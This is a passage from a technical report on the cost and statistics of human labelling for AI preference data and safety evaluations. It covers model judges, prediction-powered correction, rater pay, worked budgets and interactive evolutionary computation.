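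The eight rounds produced about a million pairs. A second stage needed no further human labels. The reward model accepted public labels that matched its predictions and passed the rest to the language models. The final dataset had 26 million pairs.

Giving the language models human-labelled examples improved the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.9 points over unguided machine labelling. This took little human effort, but having people filter the pairs improved the score by 2.3 points.

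A much smaller set of human labels can also train a labeller from scratch. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) used a linear probe as the labeller. The probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers inside a language model as it processes a response. They fitted the weights on 500 labelled pairs and used the probe to label up to 50,000 more. Language models trained on the probe's labels beat those trained directly on the 500 pairs. In most settings they were also competitive with models trained on 50 to 100 times as many original labels, although a language model, not people, decided which responses were better.

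On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the probe matched the human label only 57% to 62% of the time. If its errors were random, a label that matches 60% of the time would carry $(2 \times 0.6 - 1)^2$, or 4%, of the information in a human label. At that rate, 50,000 probe labels would be worth about 2,000 human labels, or roughly 1,000 to 2,900 across the 57% to 62% range. So the probe turns 500 labels into the equivalent of a few thousand at most, which is still useful.

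#### Copying the judge

Galatolo and Beloucif also asked language models to label the pairs directly. Qwen 3 14B matched 90% of the labels in Nectar, a public dataset in which a language model ranked the responses. It matched only 47% of the labels in Anthropic's data, where people compared the responses, which is no better than guessing. Noise in Anthropic's labels accounts for some of the difference, but high agreement with another model's labels is weak evidence of agreement with people.

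The problem may be worse for people whose preferences are unusual. Before preference training, a language model's internal patterns differed between preferred and rejected responses in PRISM, a dataset with raters from many countries. After training, the difference was much weaker or absent. Galatolo and Beloucif conclude that a model trained on one group's preferences may be unfit to judge for another. Their evidence comes from the internal patterns of small models, so a developer should check the conclusion by comparing a judge model's ratings with the group's own.

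Random errors make model labels less informative, but a reward model will learn a systematic preference in those labels. Suppose people are evenly split between long and short answers, while a model judge picks the longer one 60% of the time. If a developer mixes 10,000 human labels with 90,000 from the judge, the longer answer wins 59% of the comparisons, and the reward model learns to favour length. Model judges are known to favour their own responses, longer responses and responses that contain lists.

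Adding more LLM judges may not help, because they tend to make the same mistakes. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that correlated errors can leave a large panel with few effective votes. By the design-effect formula, if the correlation between judges were 0.5, 32 judges would provide about as much information as two independent ones.

#### Weighting the two kinds of label

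Developers who have both human and model labels can give the model labels less weight in training. Suppose 45,000 labels come from people and 110,000 from a model judge that matches people 68% of the time, with random errors. Each model label is then worth 13% of a human one, so the model labels should add the equivalent of about 14,000 human labels. But if training counts every label equally, the noise in the model labels cancels almost all of that benefit, and the mixture is worth only about 46,000 human labels. Giving each model label 0.36 times the weight of a human label raises the total to about 59,000.

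Real errors aren't random, so Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, learned the weights from data. Their program trains a reward model and tests it on a small, trusted set of comparisons. It then calculates how the test result would change if each training label counted slightly more or less, and adjusts the weights accordingly. They used 155,577 human comparisons from the chatbot comparison site Arena and Gemini 3 Flash's labels for the same pairs. Mixing human and model labels with the learned weights produced a better reward model than using human labels alone or an equally weighted mixture.

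The weights also helped when all the labels came from people, reducing the error measure on science, maths and coding comparisons by 15%. But the two trusted sets used to learn the weights contained 3,000 and 6,796 comparisons, and collecting such a set from experts may use up most of the savings. Any bias in the trusted set also carries over to the weights, because that set defines what counts as a good label.

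### Correcting a model judge with human judgements

In an evaluation, a few human judgements can remove a model judge's bias from an average, even if nobody knows what the bias is. The method is called prediction-powered inference. It starts from the fact that, for any response, the human verdict equals the model's verdict plus the difference between the two. The same is true of averages, so

$$\text{true failure rate} = \text{average model verdict} + \text{average (human} - \text{model) difference}$$

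The first average is cheap to measure on a large sample. The second needs human judgements, but only on a small random sample. If $\tilde{s}$ is the model's verdict and $s$ the human one, with 1 for a failure and 0 for an acceptable response, the estimate from $N$ responses that only the model judged and $n$ that both judged is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde{s}_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(s_j - \tilde{s}_j)$$

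Suppose a model judge flags 13.0% of 10,000 responses. People and the model both judge another 400, with these results:

| | Model flags | Model passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People find a failure** | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| **People find no failure** | 18 | 342 | 360 |
| **Total** | 50 | 350 | 400 |

The model missed 8 failures and raised 18 false alarms, so the average difference is (8 − 18)/400, or −2.5 percentage points. The corrected failure rate is 13.0% − 2.5%, or 10.5%.

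The correction is itself an estimate from 400 responses, so it adds uncertainty. The variance of the result is

$$\frac{\text{Var}(\tilde{s})}{N}+\frac{\text{Var}(s-\tilde{s})}{n}$$

which gives a margin of error of 2.6 points. The 400 human judgements alone would have given 10.0% with a margin of 2.9 points, so 10,000 model verdicts have bought very little.

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a better estimate that relies less on the model. It multiplies every model verdict by a number $\lambda$, in both the average and the correction. The result is unbiased for any fixed $\lambda$, even if the model is biased. The estimate ignores the model's verdicts at $\lambda = 0$ and counts them in full at $\lambda = 1$. The best value here is about 0.59, which gives an estimate of 10.3% with a margin of 2.2 points. Without the model, a developer would need about 720 human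 judgements to get the same margin.

#### How many human judgements the correction needs

Zhu and Gligorić (2026), in *Paying for Too Many Tokens?*, applied the method to short videos. The tasks were to label the sentiment of characters in clips from the sitcom *Friends* and to sort TikTok videos into 18 topics. For the *Friends* clips, they tested whether main characters expressed each sentiment more often than supporting ones. For all three sentiments, the corrected 95% intervals contained the answer from the full set of human labels. They also cite a 2025 study of images in which uncorrected model labels gave unreliable intervals even at 90% accuracy, while a similar correction gave reliable ones with a few hundred human labels.

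However, a reliable interval can still be wide. The model assigned the hashtag for funny videos to 10.7% of TikTok videos, while the creators had used it on 5.0%. The correction lowered the estimate to 7.0%, with an interval from 3.1% to 11.0%, which was too wide to rule out either figure. Neither task was a safety test. In a safety test with a failure rate of 1%, 200 human judgements would probably include only one or two failures.

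The sentiment task also shows why the correction is necessary. With the setting that labelled individual clips most accurately, the main cast appeared to express negative sentiment less often than the supporting cast, but human labels showed the opposite.

An ordinary confidence interval can be unreliable if developers keep adding human judgements until the result looks good. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) provides an interval that stays valid whenever they stop. Its method also uses the model's verdicts to decide which items people should check.

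### How much a model judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit on these savings. With $n$ human judgements on randomly chosen items and any number of yes-or-no verdicts from a model judge, no unbiased method that treats the judge as a black box can do better than

$$\frac{n}{1-\rho^2}$$

human judgements alone. Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the human and model verdicts. In the worked example $\rho^2$ is 0.46, so 400 human judgements can never be worth more than about 745, even if the model judges a billion responses.

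Their main result concerns a model judge that is no better than the system it judges. If the judge agrees with people at least half of the time, but no more often than the system gives a good response, $\rho^2$ is at most 0.5. Adding the judge is then at most as useful as doubling the number of human judgements.

The reason is clearest in a safety test where the system fails 1% of the time and the judge is wrong 2% of the time. The judge's mistakes then outnumber the failures, and measuring those mistakes takes at least as much human work as counting the failures directly. Reducing $\lambda$ recovers some of the judge's value, but never enough to more than double the effective sample. A judge that catches every failure and raises as many false alarms as there are failures comes close to doubling it.

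This makes model judges least useful for the safest systems. The table gives the greatest possible multiple for a judge that catches 80% of failures:

| True failure rate | Judge passes 95% of acceptable responses | Judge passes 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.9 | 3.3 |
| 1% | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 0.1% | 1.01 | 1.06 |

At a failure rate of 0.1%, the better judge agrees with people on 99% of responses, but it reduces the number of human judgements a developer needs by at most 6%. High agreement is therefore poor evidence that a judge will reduce the number needed. The 3.3 in the table is possible because the judge makes far fewer mistakes than the system does.

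The savings in practice were even smaller. Dorner and colleagues tested 2024 models as judges on a multiple-choice exam and on chatbot comparisons, and the upper limit on the savings stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged a much weaker one. In earlier studies they reviewed, the gain in effective sample size rarely exceeded 50%. Today's judges are more capable, but so are the systems they judge, and the theorem depends on how the two compare.

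A judge's uncorrected scores can rank systems in reverse order of accuracy. This happens on yes-or-no questions when every system correctly answers all the questions the judge would, plus some the judge gets wrong. The judge marks each of those extra correct answers as an error, so the best system gets the lowest score.

Asking the judge for a probability instead of a yes or no preserves more information. Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, tried this with three models on news sentences, online comments and reports of protests. After human correction, using probabilities reduced the estimation error by 3.4% to 20.8%. But on the comments, which concerned hate speech, a simple correction that gave the model's output full weight still produced larger errors than human labels alone for two of the three models. When Wang and Li used some of the human labels to learn how much weight to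 give the output, all nine combinations of model and dataset had smaller errors than human labels alone. Dorner and colleagues show that a version of the factor-of-two limit also applies to probabilities.

A developer can also ignore the judge where it is unreliable. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) used 100 to 500 human comparisons and found that model preferences correlated only weakly with human ones, so the ordinary correction barely helped. A method that first learned where model and human preferences tended to agree did significantly better.

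The theorem allows larger savings when judging is much easier than answering. Even a weak model can easily check whether a reply contains a phone number, but checking whether medical advice is safe may be as hard as giving it. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) accepts model ratings in place of human ones for low-stakes work with a well-defined question, but keeps expert ratings as the standard for safety and mental health.

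### Screening for rare failures

The limits above assume that people judge a random sample. When failures are rare, a developer can instead run a classifier over many responses and have people judge every response it flags, plus a random sample of the rest. The classifier can be a model judge or something simpler.

Suppose a classifier screens 100,000 responses and flags 1,000. People judge all 1,000 and find 80 real failures. They then judge 2,000 of the 99,000 unflagged responses and find none. Because each of those 2,000 represents 49.5 unflagged responses, the estimated number of failures is

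$$80 + 49.5 \times 0 = 80$$

or 0.08%. If people had found one failure in the unflagged sample, the estimate would have jumped to about 130.

The upper limit has to allow for failures that the classifier missed. By the rule of three, 2,000 clean responses rule out a failure rate above about 0.15% among the unflagged ones, which could still mean 148 missed failures. Adding the 80 known ones gives an upper limit of 228 failures, or 0.23%. The limit depends almost entirely on the size of the unflagged sample:

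| Unflagged responses judged, with no failures | Failures the classifier could have missed | Upper limit on the overall rate |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 590 | 0.67% |
| 2,000 | 148 | 0.23% |
| 10,000 | 30 | 0.11% |

The 1,000 flagged responses contribute 80 failures in every row. If people judged only half of these responses, that count would be uncertain by about 17 either way, which is small compared with 148. So once people have judged a fair number of flagged responses, judging more unflagged ones does more to lower the upper limit than judging further flagged ones.

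Without a classifier, 3,000 judgements of random responses from the same system would probably find about 3 failures, and the upper limit on the failure rate would be 0.26%. Screening therefore barely improves the case that the system is safe, but it helps much more in showing that the system is unsafe, because it raises the lower limit from about 0.03% to 0.08% and provides 80 failures to study. The flagged batch is also easier to judge well because failures are more common in it, at 8%.

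Planted failures can give an upper limit with 50 human judgements instead of thousands, but this requires the stronger assumption that they are as easy to catch as real failures. If the classifier catches 40 of 50 planted failures, its sensitivity is probably at least 66%, so the 80 real failures it found imply a total of no more than about 121, or 0.12%. A developer can plant only the kinds of failure that someone has thought of, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) warns that a judge's performance can be uneven across the responses in a test. A classifier might catch nearly every explicit request for a weapon but miss the same request in Welsh, and people would have a chance to notice this only by checking the random sample of unflagged responses.

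## What ratings cost, with two budgets worked through

A developer still has to pay for the human judgements that a model judge can't replace. Multiplying the number of judgements by the time each takes and the hourly wage gives a quick estimate, but in both budgets below the final price is more than twice that. A fuller formula is

$$\text{price}=\frac{w\,(Jt+H)+A}{1-m}$$

Here $J$ is the number of judgements, including repeats, check items and work that the developer later rejects, and $t$ is the hours each one takes. $H$ is the paid time raters spend on training and starting each session, and $w$ is their hourly pay. $A$ is the pay of experts who write check items or adjudicate flags. The vendor keeps a share $m$ of the price.

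### Pay and price

Prolific, a British platform that recruits people for online studies and data work, charges companies a fee of 42.857% on top of what participants earn, so paying raters $70 costs a company $100. Prolific's *What is your pricing?* lists a lower fee of 33.3% for universities and non-profits, so the same $70 costs them $93.33.

Figures for Mercor, a San Francisco company that hires professionals to train AI models, are less exact. The Swedish business site Dagens PS reports that Mercor pays out over $4 million a day and that its gross revenue passed an annual rate of $2 billion in June 2026. Four million dollars a day is $1.46 billion a year, which would leave Mercor about 27% of what its clients pay. This is a rough estimate because the two figures may come from different months. *Mercor*, an article in an investment newsletter, puts the company's share at about 35%, and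 Contrary Research reports that Mercor kept roughly 30% of its first client's payments. A 30% share, which also matches Prolific's corporate fee, seems a reasonable assumption for a first budget.

A small buyer may get a different deal, since about 91% of Mercor's $614 million in gross revenue for the first half of 2026 came from makers of AI foundation models, according to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*.

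Fees can also depend on the number of raters per item. Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Pricing* lists a 20% fee, plus another 20% on tasks that ten or more people completed. At $1 a judgement, an item costs $10.80 with nine raters and $14 with ten, including fees. Mechanical Turk closed on 30 September 2026, but a developer choosing K should check whether a vendor's fee rate also rises above a certain number of raters.

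### What raters earn

| Kind of work | Hourly pay in dollars | What the figure is |
|---|---|---|
| General crowd work | 8 minimum, 12 recommended | Platform rule |
| Simple AI-training tasks | 12–25 | Estimate from job sites |
| Average AI trainer | 31 | Estimate from job sites |
| Captioning and rating videos | Up to 45 | Advertised |
| Software engineering | Up to 120 | Advertised |
| Law | 60–150, and up to 400 for civil rights attorneys | Advertised |
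| Finance | 60–180 | Advertised |
| Condensed matter physics | 170 | Advertised |
| Medicine | 110–250 | Advertised |

Prolific sets the crowd-work minimum. Dagens PS took the main ranges for doctors, lawyers and finance experts from Mercor's advertisements, and the lower estimates from Mercor's summary of data on three job sites. The rates for physicists, software engineers and civil rights attorneys come from recruiters' advertisements that Bloomberg described and PYMNTS summarised. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* describes the video work, in which a trained video editor captions clips and rates generated ones. Some people earn far more than anyone in the table, according to the title of Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026).

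Mercor's average hourly pay seems to have risen during the year. Fortune (2026) reported a claimed average of $86 in January, and Dagens PS later found a figure of $111 on the company's website. Higher pay for the same work or a larger share of doctors and lawyers could explain the increase.

Job-board data cover more vendors, but they too record only advertised rates. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* gave a median of $50 an hour in early December 2026, based on 3,262 advertised rates, with a typical range of $35 to $150. *The AI Training Rate Card*, from the same site, put the median for safety testing open to US residents at $90, with medians of $50 at Mercor and $150 at AfterQuery. For medicine and nursing, platform medians ran from $37 to $180. The vendor can therefore affect the rate as much as the subject does, though some of the medical range may reflect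 different jobs, since a nurse and a surgeon may both count as medicine.

Workers don't always receive the advertised rate. Dagens PS cites a Finnish broadcaster's report on a company that offered Swedish-speaking labellers €26 an hour or more, but workers described pay as low as €3. In Bianet's *Humans in the machine*, a contractor recalls that a client sharply cut the time allowed for each task, and workers then got nothing for tasks that ran over. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* lists unpaid training and waiting for work among the problems of US data workers. The budgets below include pay for training.

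### How fast people judge

Few published studies measure how fast raters work, and the speed varies greatly with the length of the item. Raters comparing pairs of stories judged 9 to 33 pairs an hour, while students labelling tweets in Setswana eventually managed over 400 an hour.

Alseelawi and Aljumaily (2026), in *Qistas*, plan to test whether language models treat Iraq's social and religious groups alike. They had not run any model when they published the protocol. Two people would judge 600 responses from each of 12 systems, which makes 14,400 judgements. The plan assumes 25 judgements an hour, or 2 minutes 24 seconds each. They call this rate conservative, but it is not a measurement. At that rate the judging would take 576 hours, and at an assumed $50 an hour, the pay would come to $28,800.

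Each rating takes at least as long as reading the item. A typical item in NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference data has about a thousand words, which take four minutes to read at an assumed 250 words a minute. The rater then has to choose a response and write a justification. Timing the pilot is the cheapest way to get a reliable figure for the total time per rating.

### Buying from a vendor

Lambert estimates that a smaller six-week contract for preference data costs about $500,000. That averages about $83,000 a week, including the early weeks, when buyers discard the largest share of the data.

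Developers aim to see the data visibly improving the model by week four or five. A developer whose training software isn't ready when the first batch arrives can't tell the vendor what to fix. Lambert describes inexperienced teams that reach the last weeks still collecting comparisons of responses from models they don't trust. Vendors schedule mathematics and coding raters weeks ahead, so developers can't always delay the work.

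He also warns that vendors have repeatedly failed to deliver what they had agreed to until the customer threatened legal or financial action. Default terms often prohibit the buyer from releasing the results openly. First batches are often discounted, so they are a poor guide to the price of later ones. A contract should state who pays for rejected work, since that can change the total cost by more than a tenth.

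### A preference dataset

Suppose a developer wants 20,000 usable comparisons with one label each. At an assumed four minutes per comparison and $30 an hour, the rating alone takes 1,333 hours and costs $40,000. The second column of the table gives the other assumptions.

| Item | Assumption | Hours | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 usable comparisons | 4 minutes each, at $30 an hour | 1,333 | $40,000 |
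| 5,000 rejected comparisons | A fifth of the 25,000 collected | 333 | $10,000 |
| 2,500 second verdicts | A tenth of the 25,000, to measure agreement | 167 | $5,000 |
| 1,250 judgements of check items | One for every 20 comparisons collected | 83 | $2,500 |
| Starting each session | 15 minutes for every 20 judgements | 359 | $10,800 |
| Training | 8 hours for each of 30 raters | 240 | $7,200 |
| Answers to 100 check items | An expert, 12 minutes each, at $100 an hour | 20 | $2,000 |
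| **Total pay** | | **2,536** | **$77,500** |
| **Price** | The vendor keeps 30% | | **$110,700** |

The price is 2.8 times the first estimate, or about $5.50 per usable comparison.

The session cap determines how many raters are needed. A session of 20 judgements takes 80 minutes, close to the best length in the fatigue example. At two sessions a day, one rater would need about 719 working days to make the 28,750 judgements. Thirty raters would finish in 24 working days, just under five weeks. A week of training and piloting beforehand brings the total to about six weeks.

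If raters instead worked six hours a day after a single start-up, 13 people could finish in the same time, and the price would fall by about $18,000. The saving would not be worthwhile if errors rose as fast as in the fatigue example. But a rater with capped hours earns only $95 a day, so many would probably look for other rating work in the afternoon, which would partly defeat the cap's purpose.

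The time per comparison affects the price more than any of the overheads. If a comparison takes eight minutes instead of four, the same schedule needs 60 raters and the price rises to about $219,000. If it takes four minutes but raters earn Mercor's average of $111 an hour instead of $30, the price rises to about $402,000, or $20 per usable comparison. At four minutes each, Lambert's $500,000 would buy about 90,000 usable comparisons at $30 an hour, or 25,000 at $111.

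A developer can also use the unit price to decide whether to buy more comparisons. In the earlier learning-curve example, the next percentage point of accuracy took about 11,000 more, which would cost about $61,000 at $5.50 each.

### A safety evaluation

Detecting a failure rate of 0.1% with 95% probability takes 2,995 responses if raters make no mistakes. If three raters judge each response and the majority decides, that requires 8,985 judgements. At an assumed 25 judgements an hour and $50 an hour, they take about 359 hours and cost about $18,000 in pay.

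The table shows how that figure changes, assuming experts earn $150 an hour and judge as fast as general raters. In the plans with one rater, raters catch 80% of failures and pass 99% of acceptable responses, and three experts each spend five minutes on every flagged response.

| Plan | Responses | Rating hours | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target of 0.1%, three raters | 2,995 | 359 | $18,000 |
| The same, with expert raters | 2,995 | 359 | $53,900 |
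| Target of 0.1%, one rater plus adjudication | 3,744 | 160 | $9,000 |
| Target of 0.01%, three raters | 29,956 | 3,595 | $179,700 |
| Target of 0.01%, one rater plus adjudication | 37,445 | 1,592 | $89,000 |

One rater plus adjudication costs half as much as three raters, even though it covers more responses. If each rater catches 80% of failures and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three catches about 90%. The test with one rater is still slightly more likely to find at least one failure (95%, compared with 93% for the test with three), but it needs about 750 more prompts.

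A target ten times lower costs ten times as much. The overheads also raise the totals. The full price includes these assumed inputs:

- An expert writes 50 planted failures, at 12 minutes each and $150 an hour, and they go through the same rating process as the real responses.
- Raters get eight hours of training each, and 15 paid minutes to start every 80-minute session.
- Each rater works two sessions a day, and the rating takes two weeks.
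- The vendor keeps 30% of the price.

Testing for the 0.1% target costs about $41,000 with three raters per response and requires a team of 14. With one rater plus adjudication, it costs about $21,000 and requires a team of six. Testing for a 0.01% target with three raters per response would take the team of 14 about 19 weeks.

The estimate for expert pay may be too low. If a doctor needs five minutes to check medical advice instead of 2 minutes 24 seconds, the $53,900 rises to about $112,000. Having general raters flag suspicious responses for doctors to judge costs much less, but it works only if the general raters can recognise unsafe medical advice. Planting a few responses with unsafe medical advice in the pilot would test this.

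### What to cut first

The developer should choose the cuts before seeing any results, because otherwise it is tempting to drop whichever part of the test looks bad. Alseelawi and Aljumaily fix their budget for human judging before they freeze the set of test items, then reduce the size of the test to fit. They list three cuts in order:

| Plan | Responses judged per system | Rater-hours |
|---|---|---|
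| Full plan | 600 | 576 |
| Ask each question about a documented event twice instead of three times | 510 | 490 |
| Also have people check 10% instead of 15% of the answers used to compare quality and tone | 450 | 432 |
| Also test 10 systems instead of 12 | 450 | 360 |

They enlarged one part of the test, where a model gets two requests that differ only in the group they mention. With 30 pairs, the test could detect bias only if at least about 91% of one-sided refusals fell on the same group. Using 50 pairs lowered that threshold to 84%, assuming the model refuses exactly one request in 30% of pairs. Human checks on the extra pairs add about 58 rater-hours to the full plan.

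Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, also had to make cuts when testing systems that answer questions with citations. A sentence could cite up to 20 passages, and judges could not check them all. To cover more topics, the team had judges check only the first citation for each sentence, so the results can't show how often the later citations support their sentences. Even with this cut, the budget covered only 36 topics, with 10,907 judgements in total.

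Their judges saw GPT-4o's verdict before giving their own on 14 of the topics. Showing judges a model's verdict to save time probably makes their own verdicts less independent. Judges matched GPT-4o 72% of the time on those topics, compared with 56% on the 22 topics where they didn't see its verdicts. Some of the extra agreement may have come from judges correcting their own errors, since a separate judge who reviewed a sample of disagreements sided more often with GPT-4o than with the original judge.

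The simplest way to cut the cost of a preference dataset is to collect fewer comparisons. Going from 20,000 to 10,000 would save about $54,000 of the $110,700. In the earlier learning-curve example, it would also lower accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, a loss the developer can still measure.

A safety evaluation supports specific claims, and each cut gives one up. A sensible order is:

1. **Extra verdicts.** Moving from three raters to one plus adjudication roughly halves the cost. The developer can no longer say how opinion divides on each response, but can still estimate overall agreement by sending a tenth of the responses to a second rater.
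2. **Repeated responses to the same prompt.** The developer can no longer say how consistently the system handles a particular prompt. The overall failure rate becomes only slightly less precise if responses to the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together.
3. **Whole systems, languages or topics.** The developer can make no claim about the ones left out, but the claims about the rest stay as strong as before. Cutting every group a little could leave too few responses to say anything about any of them.
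4. **The target failure rate.** Testing for 0.3% instead of 0.1% takes 998 responses instead of 2,995. A clean result then rules out only rates above about one in 333, instead of one in 1,000.
5. **Expert raters.** Without them, the developer can claim only that general raters saw no problem, which means little for medical or legal advice. Dropping the specialist topics is usually better.
6. **Training and planted failures.** These should go last. Writing and rating the planted failures takes only about $1,800 of the $28,800 in pay for the three-rater test. Without them, the developer can't tell whether a clean result means that the system is safe or that the raters missed its failures.

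## How these limits compare with interactive evolutionary computation

Interactive evolutionary computation (IEC) is a way to search for something that a person can recognise but can't specify, such as an attractive picture or a comfortable setting for a hearing aid. A program proposes candidates, a person judges them, and the program uses those judgments to propose better ones. An IEC program usually relies on one person, rather than the teams in the budgets above, so that person's patience limits the search.

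### One search, step by step

Takagi (2001), in *Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, surveyed about 250 papers from the field. One of the programs he describes is SBART, which evolves abstract pictures. Each picture comes from a mathematical formula that turns the position of every pixel into a colour. A search goes like this:

1. The program displays pictures from 20 formulas.
2. The user picks the pictures they like.
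3. The program makes 20 new formulas by recombining parts of the chosen ones and changing some parts at random.
4. The user looks at the 20 new pictures and picks again, and the cycle continues until one of the pictures is good enough.

Each cycle is called a generation. After 15 generations, the user has looked at 300 pictures and made 15 rounds of picks. In other IEC programs the user scores every candidate, so the same search would take 300 ratings. Takagi notes that scores guide the search better than picks but tire the user more.

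### How much one person will do

According to Takagi, people will usually sit through at most 10 or 20 generations. He gives no single figure for candidates per generation, because that depends on how many pictures fit on a screen or how many sounds a person can remember. Takagi and Pallez (2009), in *Paired Comparisons-based Interactive Differential Evolution*, later put the usual range at 10 to 20 candidates and 10 to 20 generations. A user who rates every candidate would therefore make 100 to 400 judgements. Pallez, Collard and colleagues (2007), in *Eye-Tracking Evolutionary Algorithm to minimize user fatigue in IEC*, give about 20 for both numbers, which is the top of that range.

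These figures describe common practice rather than the results of an experiment that measured when users gave up or started to judge carelessly. Takagi and Pallez allow that some people might manage 30 generations. The patent application *Methods and systems for interactive computing* is no more exact. It says that simple genetic algorithms may need hundreds or thousands of evaluations, and that most people tire long before the search reaches its best result.

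Many searches need fewer judgements than that. In one project in Takagi's survey, children evolved the movements of Lego robots by choosing the ones they preferred. With nine robots per generation, they got interesting movements after five to seven generations, or 45 to 63 candidates.

In another project, a program searched for a mixture of five kinds of coffee bean that would taste like a target coffee. It found one that professional tasters couldn't distinguish from the target. It didn't have to reproduce the target's recipe, because any mixture that tasted the same was equally good. Takagi describes the goal of an IEC search as an area rather than a point, and a large area is easier to find.

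### Making each judgement easier

The simplest way to reduce fatigue is to use a rating scale with fewer levels. People can't perceive the difference between a 62 and a 63 out of 100. In user tests, scales with five or seven levels significantly reduced fatigue, although Takagi doesn't report by how much. Coarse scores also give the program less information, but in simulations this slowed the search significantly only after tens or hundreds of generations, when most users would already have stopped.

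Small changes to the interface can matter too. Takagi describes tests in which people judged different ways of processing recorded speech. Switching to a new recording at each generation worked better than using one recording throughout or assigning recordings at random. A single play button that moved on automatically after each rating worked better than 20 buttons that let the user replay any sound.

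Another approach gives the user more control over the search. In a program for reconstructing a suspect's face, a user who thought the eyes were right could lock them while the rest of the face continued to evolve. Each step took 30% longer, but the whole search took less time and the final face was significantly closer to the target.

#### Paired comparisons

Comparing two candidates at a time is easier than comparing 20, especially for sounds and films, which the user can't take in at a glance. A knockout tournament among 16 candidates takes 15 comparisons. It identifies the winner but gives little information about the others, since the second-best candidate may lose to the winner in the first round.

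Takagi and Pallez tried a different method, differential evolution. For each existing candidate, the program takes the difference between two other candidates, adds part of it to a third, and mixes the result with the existing candidate to make a challenger. The user compares the challenger with the existing candidate, and the better one survives. Comparing only two candidates at a time makes each judgement easier, but it doesn't reduce the number of judgements, since 16 candidates still need 16 comparisons per generation.

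Takagi and Pallez tested the method on a simulated user whose preferences formed a landscape with four overlapping hills. They ran each search 100 times for 100 generations. In the simplest landscape, with three adjustable parameters, differential evolution became significantly better than the alternatives after about 10 generations, or 160 comparisons. With five or more parameters, it took about 40 generations, or 640 comparisons. Real users would probably stop long before 640 comparisons, so the advantage would come too late to help them on harder tasks. Takagi and Pallez planned to test real users next.

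#### Eye-tracking

Pallez and colleagues proposed replacing explicit ratings with scores from an eye-tracker, on the assumption that people look longer and more often at better candidates. They applied the method to One-Max, a standard test problem in which the goal is a string of all ones. Each 24-digit string appeared as a colour, with 24 ones shown as white, so the user's task was to look for the brightest of eight colours on the screen.

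An eye-tracker was too expensive for Pallez and colleagues, so they had users move a mouse to wherever they were looking. They call this tedious and report no numerical results. They estimate that real eye-tracking would at least double the number of generations a person could complete, but they didn't test this. They also acknowledge that a user who spends less time looking may be bored or may be near the end of a successful search. Raters' response times are ambiguous in much the same way. A rater might also look longest at a response because it is confusing, which would make looking time an unsafe measure for judging text.

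### Letting a model do some of the judging

A program can also learn to predict the user's scores. Researchers call the learned function a surrogate because it stands in for the person. One early version in Takagi's survey scored 200 candidates by their similarity to ones the user had already rated, then displayed only the ten with the highest predicted scores. Over 15 generations, the user would rate 150 candidates and the program would score 3,000.

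However, a surrogate that predicts scores well doesn't necessarily make rating less tiring. Takagi describes a program that displayed candidates in order of their predicted scores, so that users could compare similar ones side by side. The predictions were good in simulations, but tests with people found no significant reduction in fatigue. Another method, which speeds up the search by fitting a simple curve to the scores, was significantly faster on seven mathematical test problems, but a test found no significant reduction in fatigue when people used it to evolve drawings of faces. These failures are a reason for caution about methods for reducing the number of human labels needed that researchers have tested only with simulated raters or language-model judges.

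*Reducing Human Fatigue in Interactive Evolutionary Computation through Fuzzy Systems* reports a more encouraging result for the design of a tiny vibrating component. A surrogate with four simple rules predicted users' scores correctly 77% of the time on average, equivalent to 51% less human effort. Four machine-learning methods did well in validation but were less accurate than the simple rules on data from the user tests, because people scored the designs so differently.

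In 2005, Xavier Llorà, Kumara Sastry and others proposed a surrogate that learns from choices instead of scores. The University of Illinois describes the method in three steps:

1. The program records the user's choices as a partial order. If the user prefers A to B and B to C, then A also ranks above C, but a candidate D that the user compared only with C may have no known position relative to A.
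2. The program fills in the gaps to produce a complete ranking.
3. It fits a scoring function to the ranking and searches for new candidates that score highly, so the user has to judge fewer of them.

A reward model also turns choices into scores, though developers usually fit it directly to the comparisons with the Bradley–Terry formula.

Pei and Takagi (2018), in *Research Progress Survey on Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, note that one user provides too few examples to train an accurate neural network as a surrogate, and that the search may finish before the model is ready. Users also score each picture relative to the others on the screen. A picture that earned four out of five in the second generation might earn only two in the fifteenth, when the other pictures are better, and a surrogate trained on both scores would get contradictory evidence. Comparisons between two responses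 to the same prompt avoid this problem.

Pei and Takagi describe a program that works around the shortage of data by keeping models of earlier users. It uses whichever model best predicts the new user's first ratings until it has enough data to build a new one. Sfikas, Liapis and Yannakakis (2023), in *Controllable Exploration of a Design Space via Interactive Quality Diversity*, object that surrogate models make the user's control less immediate and can fit the latest choices too closely or too loosely. In their own program for designing apartment layouts, the user picks one of four plans and the program then explores similar ones. In tests with artificial users, it found layouts that suited their tastes better than an undirected search did.

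The user can also give feedback less often. Quiroz, Louis and colleagues kept a large population of candidates and asked the user to pick the best of a small subset once every few generations. On the One-Max test problem, this took a tenth as many user evaluations as a standard program with a small population.

### Sharing the search among many people

Picbreeder is a website where visitors breed pictures and can continue from pictures that others have made. Secretan, Beato and colleagues present it in *Picbreeder* as a test of whether combining feedback from many users can improve the quality and quantity of the results. Stanley reports in *The Picbreeder Experiment* that over 1,000 users had evolved almost 10,000 pictures after seven years. That is only about ten pictures per user, but if ten people in succession each contributed 15 generations, the last picture would be the product of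 150 generations. The totals don't show whether each person tired any less.

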